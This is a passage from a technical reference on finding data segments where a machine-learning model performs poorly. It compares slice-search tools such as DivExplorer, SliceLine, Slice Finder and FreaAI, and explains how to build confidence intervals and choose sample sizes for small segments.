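In *Looking for Trouble*, Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis define the divergence of a slice as the difference between its error rate and the rate for the whole dataset. Their tool, DivExplorer, calculates it for every slice above a minimum size. They also show that if an analyst splits a slice into finer bins that cover all of it without overlapping, at least one bin has a divergence at least as large as the original slice's.

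The divergence of a whole slice is the weighted average of the divergences of its parts, just as a model's overall loss is the weighted average of its group losses. For a false positive rate, each part is weighted by its number of negative records. An average can't be higher than all of its values, so if the whole slice is five points worse than the dataset, some part must be at least five points worse.

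Pastor and colleagues illustrate the property with the COMPAS reoffending data. They first cut the number of prior offences into three ranges (none, one to three, and more than three), then into six. The finer cut split "more than three" into "four to seven" and "more than seven". The false positive rate for "more than seven" was further above the overall rate than the rate for "more than three" was.

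An analyst who starts with wide bins and subdivides them therefore won't lose a weakness that was already visible. This guarantee covers only cuts that subdivide the old bins, so moving the cuts in the telephone example could lower the worst figure from 25% to 17%. It also doesn't apply to measures such as the AUC, which are not averages over records. Splitting a bin may not uncover a hidden weakness either. The 20-month bin had a divergence of zero, so the guarantee was only that one of its parts would be no better than average.

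This property holds for measured error rates, so some part of every segment will look at least as bad as the whole even if the model's true error rate is the same throughout and the differences are only noise. Suppose the telephone model had a true error rate of exactly 10% in every month. With three bins of 2,000 customers, the highest measured rate would average 10.6%. With 12 bins of 500 it would average 12.2%, and with 60 monthly bins of 100 it would average about 17.5%. Narrowing the bins would therefore make the worst segment look worse, on average, even though the model has no weak segment.

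Analysts should therefore set the minimum number of records per segment before choosing the number of bins. They can also compare neighbouring bins to check whether a peak is real. If the error rate really were 25% in months 11 to 15, a monthly chart would show five high bars in a row, whereas a chance peak usually has ordinary bars on either side. This check works only for ordered variables, such as age or time, not for categories such as occupation.

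### How FreaAI forms its segments

FreaAI, the IBM system that produced the *Adult* results above, chooses segments automatically. It calculates accuracy for each value of a categorical variable and has two methods for numeric variables.

The first method uses high-density intervals, where the values are most crowded. The system finds the shortest interval that contains a given proportion of the records. It then shrinks the interval by a small step, typically 5% of the records, and measures accuracy again. If accuracy falls, the smaller interval is a candidate weak segment. If accuracy rises, the model must have done worse on the records just removed, so the system checks the two strips at the edges. It later drops the densest range and repeats the search on the remaining records, until too few are left, for example 10% of the total.

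Ackerman and colleagues illustrate one step of this method on 2,159 recordings of frog calls, using a variable that describes the sound. The model's accuracy was 98.40% in the interval containing 90% of the recordings (−0.077 to 0.273) and 98.58% in the narrower interval containing 85% (−0.046 to 0.269). Because accuracy rose, the system then checked the two strips that the narrower interval leaves out. These figures imply that the strips together hold about 108 recordings and five errors, an accuracy of about 95%, compared with 98% for the whole test set. One or two fewer errors would have removed most of that difference.

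The second method fits a decision tree to a new label that is "true" for records the original model got right and "false" for those it got wrong. The system ignores the tree's accuracy on this label and keeps the branches with enough "false" records to count as weak. The same procedure also works on two or three variables at once, whereas the interval method handles only one.

Both methods are designed to produce segments that a person can understand. The researchers also tried clustering, which groups similar records without using ranges. Clustering found groups where the model performed poorly, but the researchers could not easily tell which variables were responsible, so a developer would not have known what to fix.

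FreaAI then filters the candidates. By default, accuracy in a slice must be at least 4% below the lower end of the interval for the model's overall accuracy. In *Adult*, overall accuracy was 0.852 and the lower end was 0.845, so the segment aged 33 to 64, with an accuracy of 0.797, passed. A slice must also pass a significance test and contain a minimum number of records. The paper gives this minimum as 0.5% of the model's errors or two records, whichever is higher, but the smallest slices it reports are much closer to 5%. In *Adult*, where the model made about 2,170 errors, the smallest slice has 108 records.

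On *Adult*, the interval method found 26 candidate segments from single variables and reported 25 of them, while the trees found 36 and reported 35. On the German credit dataset, which has only 300 test records, the two methods found 24 and 29 candidates, but only seven and eight, respectively, passed the significance test. Some of those that passed were tiny, such as age 21, with four people and three errors, and age 22, with seven people and four errors. Ackerman and colleagues point out that other work had identified people under 25 as a group at risk of bias in these data. The two segments are consistent with that, but 11 people are too few to support the conclusion on their own.

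Each segment FreaAI reports is a real subset of the test data with the stated accuracy. But the search follows rules of thumb, so it may miss other weak segments, and a short list does not mean the rest of the data has none.

### What current tools show

Three widely available tools divide the work between analyst and software differently. In TensorFlow Model Analysis, the Google library that Mewald announced in 2018, the developer names every slice. According to TensorFlow's setup guide, the developer can name a whole variable, such as "country", or a single value of it, such as "us". TensorFlow's *tfma.SlicingSpec* also lists a field for defining slices in SQL, the database query language. The library computes results for each value of a variable, so slicing by exact income would give a separate slice for nearly every person. The guide also describes slicing by transformed variables, so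 an analyst can first prepare a column of income bands.

Microsoft's Responsible AI dashboard can choose the segments automatically. Microsoft's *Assess errors in machine learning models* describes a tree that splits the data to separate errors from correct predictions as far as possible. Each node in the tree is a group of records. A deeper red means a higher error rate, a fuller node means a larger share of all errors (which Microsoft calls error coverage), and a thicker line leading to the node means more records. The user can also choose one or two variables and see the error rate for each segment or combination in a heat map, a grid of coloured cells.

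Microsoft's *Use the Responsible AI dashboard in Azure Machine Learning studio* explains that users can rebuild the tree from selected variables and set its maximum depth, its number of leaves (final groups) and the minimum number of records in a leaf. Selecting one variable gives the fitted cut-points described earlier. A Microsoft tutorial uses a hospital readmission model that made 168 errors on 994 diabetes patients, and suggests trying minimum leaf sizes from 1 to 100. With a minimum of 1, a leaf can contain a single patient, so its error rate can only be 0% or 100%.

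The same tutorial shows how easily a reader can confuse error coverage with error rate. Its heat map divides age into 30 or younger, 30 to 60, and over 60, and the tutorial cites the high error coverage among patients over 60 as a reason to suspect an age bias. But if most of the diabetes patients are over 60, that group will contain most of the errors even when the model is equally accurate at every age. Support for the suspicion would have to come from the error rates, read alongside the number of patients in each group.

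In a second Microsoft example, *Responsible Machine Learning with Error Analysis* (besmiranushi, 2021) analyzes a model that predicts income from census data and has an overall error rate of 23.65%. The heat map showed error rates of up to 83% for people with more education. The error tree isolated a group with an error rate of 96.77%: married people with capital gains above 4,401 and more than 12 years of education. The overall error rate is almost exactly the share of people in the *Adult* data who earn more than $50,000. The model had only three small trees, so it probably predicted "below $50,000" for nearly everyone. In that case, the dashboard mainly found the high earners, and the remedy would be a better model for the whole population rather than more data on educated married people.

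Deepchecks automates more of the search. Its check calculates a loss for each record, selects the variables that matter most to the model, and trains simple trees on pairs of them to predict the loss. It then measures the model's performance in each leaf. The user sets the smallest segment worth reporting as a fraction of the data. In the documentation's example, which uses Lending Club loans, the weakest segment is defined by interest rate alone. The model's accuracy is 62.9% on loans with a rate above 16.3%, which make up a third of the data. The table lists each segment's accuracy and share of the records but not an interval or the segment's share of the errors, so the analyst must add these. A model may also fail on a group because it makes little use of the variable that identifies the group, and the default search would then skip that variable. Users can avoid this by naming the columns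 to search.

Of the three tools, TensorFlow Model Analysis shows the clearest signs of maintenance. Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, recorded changes to its code in June 2026 and lists version 0.52.0, which works with TensorFlow 2.21. Microsoft's open-source packages have gone longer without an update. Snyk, a software security company, dates version 0.36.0 to July 2024, and DepScope, a package health tracker, still lists it as the latest version but doesn't mark it as deprecated. The newest version of Deepchecks is from December 2024, and in November 2026 the directory Enterprise DNA counted 320 days since the last change to its code. A team that adopts Microsoft's packages or Deepchecks may have to fix incompatibilities with newer software on its own. For single variables, the team needs neither, because any standard data-analysis library can produce the error table in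 a few lines of code.

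## Searching combinations of variables

A model can do badly on a combination of values even though its error rate for each value alone looks normal. Pastor and colleagues showed this with an artificial dataset of 50,000 records and ten variables, a to j, each randomly set to 0 or 1. They trained a classifier to answer "yes" when a, b and c are all equal and "no" otherwise. For the test, they flipped half of the labels among the records where a = b = c, so the classifier is wrong on about half of those records and right on all the others. The table gives the expected counts.

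| Slice | Records | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All records | 50,000 | 6,250 | 12.5% |
| a = 1 | 25,000 | 3,125 | 12.5% |
| g = 1 | 25,000 | 3,125 | 12.5% |
| a = 1, b = 1 | 12,500 | 3,125 | 25% |
| a = 1, b = 1, c = 1 | 6,250 | 3,125 | 50% |
| a = 1, b = 1, c = 0 | 6,250 | 0 | 0% |

The segments defined by a and g have the same error rate, although a helps define the weak group and g does not. The segment a = 1 contains both weak records and records that the classifier always gets right, and its error rate exactly equals the overall rate. In real samples, rates vary by a few tenths of a percentage point. In Pastor and colleagues' data, this variation gave g and h much larger gaps in false positive rate than a, b or c. An analyst who combined only the variables with large individual gaps would have started with g and h, which do not define the weak group.

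### How fast combinations multiply

The obvious remedy is to check every combination. In a dataset with ten two-valued variables, a slice can require each variable to be 0, require it to be 1, or ignore it. That makes 3¹⁰ − 1 = 59,048 slices, which a computer can check easily. But the number grows quickly with more variables. Sivaraman and colleagues point out that 100 two-valued variables give over 1.3 million slices with at most three conditions. Of these, 200 have one condition, 19,800 have two, and 1,293,600 have three.

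A search can't safely skip the slices inside one that looks fine, because error rates can rise or fall as conditions are added. In the COMPAS reoffending data, the false positive rate is 8.8% overall and 15.0% for African-American men. Among African-American men, it is 26.7% for those with more than three prior offences and 9.7% for those with none.

Slice Finder, SliceLine, DivExplorer and AutoSlicer differ mainly in which slices they skip and how they rank the ones they find. All four need numeric variables cut into segments beforehand, so a badly placed cut can hide a range where the model performs poorly.

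### Slice Finder stops at the first weak slice

Slice Finder takes a loss for each record and three settings: the number of slices to return, a minimum effect size (calculated as in the income table) and a significance level.

Slice Finder begins with all the slices that have one condition. Those that reach the minimum effect size become candidates. It tests the candidates for statistical significance, largest slice first, under a running limit on false discoveries. It reports the slices that pass and adds a condition to the others. The search ends when it has found the requested number of slices or has none left to extend. The output lists slices with fewer conditions first and orders those with the same number of conditions from largest to smallest.

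Chung and colleagues' search never adds conditions to a slice it has already reported. They reason that any slice inside a weak one is smaller and takes more conditions to describe. If a model does badly on married people in general, a separate entry for married people in each occupation would only lengthen the list.

This rule fails on the a = b = c data. Pastor and colleagues ran Slice Finder on them and got six slices with two conditions each, such as a = 1 and b = 1. Each was weak enough to report, so the search never reached the three-condition slices that cause the errors. The classifier is always right on half of the records in each reported slice, so a team that collected more data for these slices would waste half of its effort. Slice Finder found the two true sources when the researchers raised the minimum effect size to 1.65, because the two-condition slices no longer counted as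 weak. But the researchers knew what they were looking for, and a user with real data would not know to raise the threshold.

Chung and colleagues also tried fitting a decision tree to the model's errors. A tree divides the data into non-overlapping parts, so it can find at most one of two weak slices that share records. After splitting on one variable, it has trouble finding a slice defined by a different variable alone. On the *Adult* income data, the tree and the slice-by-slice search both first reported people married to a civilian spouse (14,065 people, effect size 0.58). The search then listed husbands, wives and people with two particular capital gains. The tree's other slices needed four or more conditions, and two contained only seven and five people.

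To measure accuracy, the researchers created weak slices by randomly flipping labels within them, then checked how many of the affected records each method recovered. The slice-by-slice search did consistently better than the tree on artificial data, and clustering did much worse than either. Results on *Adult* were similar, though all scores were lower, partly because finding a slice that was already weak counted as a mistake.

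The researchers also ran both methods on small samples of *Adult*. With 1/128 of the data, or about 230 people, the results agreed with those from the full dataset at 0.88, on a scale where 1 means that the slices cover the same records. Because the score counts records, it depends mostly on very large slices such as married people, about 110 of whom would be in the sample. By contrast, the slice of people with a capital gain of 3,103 has 94 records in the full data and would usually have one or none in the sample. The researchers also assumed for these tests that every slice was statistically significant, so the 0.88 doesn't show how well the methods avoid chance findings in small samples.

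### SliceLine searches exactly, using a score

Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, object that Slice Finder's rule against extending weak slices may hide the ones with the largest errors. Their method gives every slice a score and returns the highest-scoring slices, whether or not these lie inside one another:

score = weight × (slice loss / overall loss − 1) − (1 − weight) × (n / slice size − 1)

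Here n is the total number of records. The first part of the formula raises the score for a high loss, and the second lowers it for a small slice. The user chooses the weight, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much loss counts relative to size. The whole dataset always scores 0, and SliceLine reports only slices that score above 0. By default, a slice must also contain at least 32 records or 1% of the data, whichever is more.

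The weight has to be above 0.5 for any slice to score above 0. A slice's loss ratio (slice loss / overall loss) equals the slice's share of all the errors multiplied by (n / slice size). That share can't exceed 1, so the loss ratio can't exceed n / slice size. At a weight of 0.5, the penalty is therefore always at least as large as the reward. The default in the published algorithm is nevertheless 0.5, although Sagadeeva and Boehm used 0.95 in most of their experiments.

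Adding a condition to a slice never increases its number of records or its total loss, so SliceLine can skip some slices without missing any high scores. Suppose a model is wrong on 5,000 of 50,000 records, an error rate of 10%, and the minimum slice size is 500. One slice has 1,000 records and 45 errors. Any slice inside it that is large enough to report has at least 500 records and at most 45 errors, so its error rate can't exceed 9%. That is below the overall rate, so none of these slices can score above 0, and SliceLine skips them without evaluating them on the data.

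Once SliceLine has found as many slices as the user asked for, it also skips any group of slices that can't beat the lowest score on the list. The result is exact, meaning the slices it returns have the highest scores among all slices that meet the minimum size.

For the same reason, the search continues past a = 1 in the a = b = c data. That slice has an average error rate, but its 3,125 errors could all fall within a much smaller slice, so SliceLine can't skip the slices inside it. At a weight of 0.95, a = 1 scores −0.05. Adding b = 1 raises the score to 0.80, and adding c = 1 raises it to 2.50. An irrelevant fourth condition, such as d = 1, leaves the error rate at 50% but halves the slice's size, so the score falls to 2.10. SliceLine would therefore rank the two true sources highest.

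SliceLine is fast partly because it does the counting as matrix multiplication, which computers do efficiently. On *Adult*, it took 5.6 seconds to search slices with up to three conditions. No *Adult* test took more than 68 seconds, even with no limit on the number of conditions. Chung and colleagues had reported more than 100 seconds for Slice Finder with a single worker process. Sagadeeva and Boehm used a machine with 112 virtual processor cores, so these times don't show how much of the gain came from the method.

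The largest test used one day of data from the advertising company Criteo, with 192 million rows and 39 variables that had 75.6 million different values between them. SliceLine searched slices with up to six conditions in under 45 minutes on a cluster of computers. The search was this fast because only 209 of those values met the minimum slice size of 1% of the data, or about 1.9 million rows. A weak slice with a million rows would not have appeared in the results. Lowering the minimum makes the search slower, and on some of the smaller datasets it increased the running time more than tenfold.

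Strongly related variables also slow the search, because adding a condition that nearly repeats an earlier one barely shrinks the slice. On three other datasets, Sagadeeva and Boehm had to stop at three or four conditions, so those results are exact only up to that limit.

### How the ranking rule changes the result

An exact search is guaranteed to find the slices with the highest scores, but the score may not match what the team cares about. In the income example from the start of this reference, with 30,000 people and an overall log loss of 0.35, the results depend heavily on the weight.

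| Slice | Loss ratio | n / slice size | Score, weight 0.95 | Score, weight 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1.17 | 1.5 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Women | 0.63 | 3 | −0.45 | −0.39 |
| Professional specialty | 1.29 | 7.5 | −0.05 | 0.22 |
| High-school graduates | 0.94 | 3.1 | −0.16 | −0.08 |
| Bachelor's degree | 1.26 | 6 | −0.01 | 0.20 |
| Master's degree | 1.40 | 18.75 | −0.51 | 0.22 |
| Doctorate | 1.60 | 75 | −3.13 | −0.15 |

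Of the groups in this table, SliceLine would report only men at a weight of 0.95, because no other group has a positive score. People with doctorates have the highest loss but by far the lowest score. Their loss is 60% above average, which adds 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57 to their score, but there are only 400 of them, so the size penalty subtracts 0.05 × 74 = 3.70. They meet the minimum size of 300, so only their low score excludes them.

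At a weight of 0.99, people with master's degrees score highest at 0.2185, just ahead of professionals at 0.2179, though rounding in the published losses could easily reverse that order. People with doctorates still score below 0. They would appear only if the weight exceeded 0.992, and would come first only if it reached about 0.997.

Slice Finder would treat the same rows differently. With a minimum effect size of 0.2, it would list men, then master's degrees, then doctorates, provided all three passed the significance test. With a minimum of 0.3, it would list only doctorates. At 0.4, the value Chung and colleagues used in several experiments, it would list none of them. A ranking by loss alone would put doctorates first with a minimum slice size of 1% of the data, but would leave them out with a minimum of 2%.

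The model and its errors are identical in every case. A team that runs a search once with the default settings could conclude that its model's main weakness is its performance on men, or on graduates, or that it has no main weakness. It is therefore worth running the search at several settings and reporting them.

### DivExplorer lists every slice above a minimum size

DivExplorer returns every slice that meets a minimum support, so no one has to decide in advance which slices are worth extending. The user supplies the data, the true labels, the predictions, an error measure and the minimum support. For each slice, the program reports the divergence from the overall error rate and a measure of statistical significance. The user can sort the list by divergence, size or significance.

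The method comes from frequent-pattern mining, which shops use to find products that customers often buy together. A set of products can't be more common than any smaller set within it, so a program can ignore every combination that contains a rare set. DivExplorer applies this to slices. If a slice is below the minimum size, so is every narrower slice within it. While the program counts the records in each slice, it also counts the errors, the correct predictions and the records that don't matter for the chosen measure, such as actual positives for a false positive rate. Calculating divergence and significance took less than 7% as long as finding the slices.

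On the a = b = c data, DivExplorer ranked the two true sources first and took about 4 seconds. Slice Finder took 18 seconds to find them, even after the researchers raised its threshold. With the minimum support at 1%, DivExplorer finished in under 20 seconds on five of the six test datasets. The German credit dataset took up to 150 seconds, although it has only 1,000 records, because its 21 variables produce a huge number of combinations. A slice at the 1% minimum contains only 10 people in that dataset, so many of the slices found are too small to mean much.

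A complete list can be too long to read. On *Adult*, with a minimum support of 5%, DivExplorer found 4,534 slices. The slice with the highest false positive rate was white, married professionals with no capital gain, at 46.9 percentage points above the overall rate. The conditions on race and capital gain add little, since the rate for all married professionals was 43.4 points above. DivExplorer can drop a slice if removing one of its conditions changes the divergence by no more than a chosen amount. With that amount set at five points, the list shrank to 40 slices, and married professionals moved to the top. The program can also divide a slice's divergence among its conditions to suggest which matter most.

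Pastor and colleagues tested whether DivExplorer's output helps people find a known fault. They trained a model on COMPAS data in which they had changed the label of everyone over 45 with a misdemeanour charge to "reoffended". They asked 35 computer science students to pick the five groups that the errors affected most. Of the students who saw only examples of right and wrong predictions, 20% named the faulty group or one of its two conditions. Of those who also saw DivExplorer's results, 89% did. Most of the students who saw Slice Finder's results named only one of the two conditions, because Slice Finder had reported each condition separately and had not gone on to search their combination. The difference is large, but each set had only about nine students, and the fault was of the kind that Slice Finder's stopping rule misses.

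### AutoSlicer tests slices across many computers

SliceLine and Slice Finder both need a metric that averages one value per record, which rules out AUC and F1. *AutoSlicer* (Liu, Rosen and Suganthan G. C., 2022) describes a Google system that accepts almost any common metric and spreads the work over many computers. It can compare a slice with the whole dataset, or an old model with a new one on the same slice.

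In AutoSlicer, the user sets a maximum number of conditions, a minimum slice size and a significance threshold. To test a slice, AutoSlicer repeatedly resamples the evaluation data and recalculates the slice's gap each time. The slice counts as significant if its gap is large compared with how much the gap varies between samples. Like Slice Finder, AutoSlicer doesn't extend slices it has already found significant.

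The system offers three ways to search. The batch search tests every slice up to the maximum number of conditions. The iterative search goes one level at a time and skips slices inside those already found. The priority search first extends the slices that came closest to being significant and stops after a set number of rounds. On census data with 3,918 records, they compared as follows:

| Search | Slices tested | Significant slices found | Processor time (hours) |
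|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | 63,861 | 303 | 114 |
| Iterative | 29,079 | 316 | 59 |
| Priority | 30,308 | 374 | 14 |

The priority search took about an eighth of the batch search's processor time. On two larger datasets, it was the only one of the three to finish within eight hours.

The counts of significant slices are harder to interpret. The priority search found 71 more than the batch search, even though the batch search tested every slice. Liu and colleagues attribute such differences to randomness in the resampling, for which they used only 20 rounds. If so, a slice's significance depends partly on chance. They also used a threshold of 0.01 and a minimum slice size of one record. With more than 60,000 tests, hundreds of slices would pass that threshold by chance even if the model were equally accurate everywhere. The results are good evidence that the priority search takes less computation,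 but weaker evidence that the slices it finds reflect real differences in the model's accuracy.

The priority search also assumes that weak slices usually lie inside slices that already look somewhat weak. Liu and colleagues checked this on two datasets, and their order found most of the significant slices sooner than a random order. On one dataset, it needed 14,000 candidates to find 90% of the slices, compared with about 20,000 for the alternatives. The a = b = c data break the assumption, since a = 1 looks no weaker than g = 1. With only ten variables, the search would still reach the right slices, but with hundreds it might stop before reaching them.

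### Newer searches

Sivaraman and colleagues compared their tool, Divisi, with a lattice search similar to Slice Finder's and a frequent-pattern search based on DivExplorer's. The two older methods both checked every slice, used the same ranking rule, and returned identical results. The differences between the published tools therefore come mostly from their rules for stopping and ranking.

To save time, Divisi picks 100 records at random by default and searches only slices that contain at least one of them. For each picked record, it scores the single conditions that the record meets, keeps the best 50, extends each by one condition, and repeats this until the slices have three conditions. A slice with 5% of the data has a 99% chance of containing at least one of the 100 records, but a slice with 1% has only a 63% chance. Users can make the search more likely to include slices where the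 model does poorly by picking only from records that the model got wrong.

On *Adult* and a dataset of airline passengers, Divisi was about as fast as the lattice search. On 200,000 reviews described by 2,000 variables, it was up to 100 times faster, while the frequent-pattern search ran out of memory. Divisi also ranks slices on one part of the data and shows their error rates on another part, which it uses much like a confirmation set.

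One of its ranking options helps identify irrelevant conditions by dividing a slice's error rate by the highest rate among the broader slices that use only some of the same conditions. For the slice a = 1, b = 1, c = 1, the result is 50% / 25% = 2, so all three conditions matter. Adding d = 1 gives 50% / 50% = 1, which means at least one condition is unnecessary.

*Incremental SliceLine for Iterative ML Model Debugging under Updates* (Zoepffel, Dionysio and Boehm) extends SliceLine to reuse the results of the previous search when the data or the model changes. After adding 12 records, the new search was 1.7 times as fast as a full one on *Adult* and about four times as fast on two other datasets, with identical results. An optional shortcut made it up to 34 times as fast. The shortcut returned the right slices in every test but isn't guaranteed to do so. The savings shrink as more of the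 data changes, so the method is most useful to a team that adds data in small batches and checks the slices after each one.

Other recent work changes what the search looks for. *SubROC* (2025) finds slices with an unusual AUC, and calculates the best result any slice in a group could reach to decide which groups to skip. Its experiments showed that a slice's size and its balance of positive and negative records affect such measures, so a high-ranking slice may simply have an unusual mix of labels. *Conformalized Exceptional Model Mining* (2025) looks for slices where a model is unusually sure or unsure, rather than unusually right or wrong.

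In *Optimal Subgroup Discovery at Every Support Threshold*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) criticize combining a group's size and deviation in a single score. Such a score commits the user to one trade-off between the two, and multiplying an unreliable estimate by the group's size doesn't make it reliable. In a simulation where a truly unusual group had 30 records, a size-weighted score ranked a larger group with no real difference above it more than 20% of the time.

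They propose finding the most unusual group at each minimum size instead. Among the rows of the income table, that group is people with doctorates when groups as small as 1% of the data count. As the minimum rises, it becomes people with master's degrees, then professionals, people with bachelor's degrees, and finally men. The team sees all five groups and can decide for itself how much size should matter.

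Yang and colleagues also allow a group to consist of several slices joined by "or". This would suit the a = b = c data, where all the other searches here have to report the weak group as two slices, one for the 0s and one for the 1s. The method first divides the data into regions where the outcome behaves the same way throughout, then combines regions to reach the required size. It had the best average rank across 19 datasets, but the task was to find unusual outcomes in general rather than model errors. To apply the method to an audit, a team would have to use the model's loss as the outcome.

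### Which search to use

For a table with a few dozen variables, the safest start is to list every slice that meets a minimum support (share of records), as DivExplorer does. The analyst should base that minimum on the smallest group that matters and the number of records needed to measure its error rate, then remove slices whose extra conditions barely change the error rate. This search finds combinations like a = b = c, and the analyst can change the ranking afterwards without repeating it.

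SliceLine is the better choice when the data are too large for that or when the loss is a number, such as log loss or squared error, rather than a yes or no. DataDome's *Sliceline* is a free Python version that needs only the data and a list of the model's errors. Running it at several weights, such as 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99, shows whether the top slices depend on the setting. SliceLine doesn't test whether its findings are due to chance, so the analyst has to check that separately.

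Slice Finder suits a team that wants a few broad groups to discuss, as long as someone then looks inside each group for a smaller one that accounts for the errors. AutoSlicer is useful for measures such as AUC and for comparing two models on very large datasets. Divisi is the practical option when there are hundreds or thousands of variables. Running it more than once with different random records reduces the risk of missing a slice.

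The team doesn't need to search for a group it already has a reason to check, such as people with doctorates or patients at a particular hospital. The analyst can calculate that group's error rate directly and report it, even if every ranking rule would have left the group out.

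## Measuring error in small segments

Any of these searches can return a slice of 50 records with twice the average error rate. The slice's rate is only an estimate of how often the model would be wrong on all similar records, and another 50 would give a different estimate. The analyst needs to know how far off the estimate could be before ranking the slice or trying to explain it.

### The standard error and the Wilson interval

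If a segment has n records and an observed error rate p, the standard error of that rate is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The standard error of a segment's error rate is roughly how much the observed rate differs from the true rate by chance. For an observed error rate p in n records, it is √(p(1 − p) / n). With 10 errors in 50 records, it is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 50) = 0.057, or 5.7 percentage points. With 100 errors in 500 records, it is 1.8 points. Because n is under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many records. For a numeric loss such as log loss, the standard error of the mean loss is the standard deviation of the losses divided by √n.

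In repeated sampling, a 95% interval should contain the true rate 95% of the time. The simplest version extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed rate, which gives 8.9% to 31.1% for 10 errors in 50 records. It works badly in small segments because the standard error is estimated from the same few records as the rate. With no errors in 20 records, the standard error is zero, so the interval contains only 0%, even though the true rate may be higher. Herlihy and colleagues tested intervals of this kind on repeated samples of 5,000 hospital admissions of diabetes patients, treating values from a much larger dataset as the true ones. When they estimated the variance separately for each group, the intervals missed the true value far too often. When they used a single per-record variance, pooled across all the groups, the intervals contained the true value about as often as they should.

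The Wilson interval avoids the problem for error rates. It includes every true rate that would put the observed rate within 1.96 standard errors, and it calculates the standard error from that true rate instead of the observed one. With z = 1.96, the formulas are

centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

For 10 errors in 50 records, the interval is centred at 22.1% with a half-width of 10.9 points, so it runs from 11.2% to 33.0%. The lower end can be checked from the standard error. If the true rate were 11.2%, the standard error would be 4.5 points, and an observed rate of 20% would be 1.96 standard errors above the true rate.

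| Errors | Records | Observed rate | Standard error (points) | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 20% | 12.6 | 5.7% to 51.0% |
| 10 | 50 | 20% | 5.7 | 11.2% to 33.0% |
| 40 | 200 | 20% | 2.8 | 15.0% to 26.1% |
| 100 | 500 | 20% | 1.8 | 16.7% to 23.7% |

The Wilson interval for no errors in 20 records is 0% to 16.1%, which is a much more believable estimate of the error rate than zero. The telephone example also uses Wilson intervals.

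A false negative rate uses only the positive records, so two misses among 10 positives give the wide interval in the first row of the table, no matter how many records the segment has in total.

These formulas also assume independent records. Herlihy and colleagues reanalysed the errors of five commercial speech recognition systems on 4,282 audio snippets from 105 speakers. When they treated every snippet as independent, they found strong evidence (p below 0.001) that race and gender had a combined effect beyond their separate effects. When they averaged each speaker's snippets first, the intervals became much wider and that evidence disappeared, although the separate effects remained. An analyst whose data contain several records per person should also average each person's records first and use the number of people as the sample size.

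### How many records it takes to detect a gap

Suppose the overall error rate is 10%, measured on so many records that it is practically exact. The analyst wants to detect a segment whose true rate is 15%. Two choices determine the number of records. With a two-sided 5% test, the analyst accepts a 5% risk of reporting a gap when there is none. With 80% power, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size. The standard approximation is

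n = [(1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90) + 0.84 × √(0.15 × 0.85)) / (0.15 − 0.10)]² ≈ 316

If the segment makes up 1% of the data, the evaluation set needs about 31,600 records, and a confirmation set with the same power needs the same number of additional records. Detecting a larger gap takes far fewer records, about 86 from the segment if its true error rate is 20%. Comparing two groups of equal size takes more because both error rates are uncertain. Distinguishing 15% from 10% then takes about 686 records in each group.

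A segment of 50 records needs at least 10 errors before its error rate is significantly above 10%. A segment with a true error rate of 15% produces that many only about 21% of the time, so the test would miss about four in five such segments.

A non-significant gap in a small segment is not evidence of equal performance. Even if the model makes 5 errors in 50 records, matching the overall rate of 10%, the confidence interval runs from 4.3% to 21.4%. The model's true error rate on this segment could be half or twice its rate elsewhere.

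Herlihy and colleagues ran into this problem when testing a model that predicts whether diabetes patients will return to hospital within 30 days. They found that accuracy and the false positive rate varied across groups defined by race, age and gender, but they found no variation in the false negative rate. The intervals for the false negative rate were very wide, and the researchers concluded that the samples were too small to tell whether it varied.

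To support a claim of equal performance, the analyst can decide in advance how large a gap would matter, then check that the whole confidence interval lies within that margin. With 20 errors in 200 records, the interval is 6.6% to 14.9%, so the segment's error rate is probably within five points of 10%, but the data don't show that it is within two.

### The tests in FreaAI and DivExplorer

FreaAI, the IBM system that looks for weak segments, tests each one by comparing it with random draws from the same evaluation set. In the German credit data, the model is right on 230 of 300 records. One slice, defined by a code for credit history, has 21 records, and the model is right on 14 of them. A random draw of 21 records would contain 16.1 right answers on average. The p-value is the chance that such a draw would contain 14 or fewer, which comes from the hypergeometric distribution:

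p = sum over x from 0 to k of C(K, x) × C(N − K, n − x) / C(N, n)

Here N is the number of records in the evaluation set (300), K the number the model got right (230), n the size of the slice (21) and k the number right in the slice (14). C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The result is about 0.19, so roughly one in five random draws of 21 records would have 14 or fewer right answers. Ackerman and colleagues calculate that the slice would have been significant at the 5% level with 12 or fewer right answers.

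That doesn't clear the slice. Its Wilson interval for the error rate is 17% to 55%, against an overall rate of 23%.

To show that the same accuracy is more statistically significant in a larger slice, Ackerman and colleagues double the example to 28 right out of 42. They report a p-value of about 0.04 and call the result significant. The exact p-value is 0.076, and a normal approximation gives 0.073, so the result for the doubled slice would still not be significant. The chance of 27 or fewer right answers is 0.036, so they may have left out the observed count of 28. Their general point holds, since doubling the slice lowers the p-value from 0.19 to 0.08.

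A slice can also pass the test even though its error rate is very uncertain. The segment of four people aged 21, with three errors, has a p-value of about 0.04, but its error rate could be anywhere from 30% to 95%. Ackerman and colleagues describe the test as an initial sanity check, and it does not correct for the number of slices searched.

DivExplorer takes a Bayesian approach. Pastor and colleagues start from the assumption that every error rate between 0% and 100% is equally likely, then update it with the data. After e errors and c correct predictions, the updated distribution (the posterior) is Beta(e + 1, c + 1). Its mean and variance are

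mean = (e + 1) / (e + c + 2)

variance = (e + 1)(c + 1) / [(e + c + 2)² × (e + c + 3)]

With 10 errors in 50 records, the posterior is Beta(11, 41). Its mean is 21.2%, its standard deviation is 5.6 points, and its central 95% runs from about 11% to 33%, almost the same as the Wilson interval. To compare a slice with the whole dataset, DivExplorer divides the difference between their posterior means by the square root of the sum of their variances. If the overall rate is 10% with negligible variance, this slice scores about 2.0. In the COMPAS reoffending data, African-American men aged 25 to 45 with more than three prior offences score 7.1 for their false positive rate, a gap that chance alone would be very unlikely to produce.

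The method still works when a slice has no usable records, such as when measuring the false positive rate in a slice without negatives. The posterior is then the starting assumption, with a mean of 50% and a very wide spread. However, the starting assumption pulls small slices towards 50%. A slice with no errors in five records gets a mean of 14%, which is worse than average for a model that is wrong 10% of the time.

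### What minimum sizes remove

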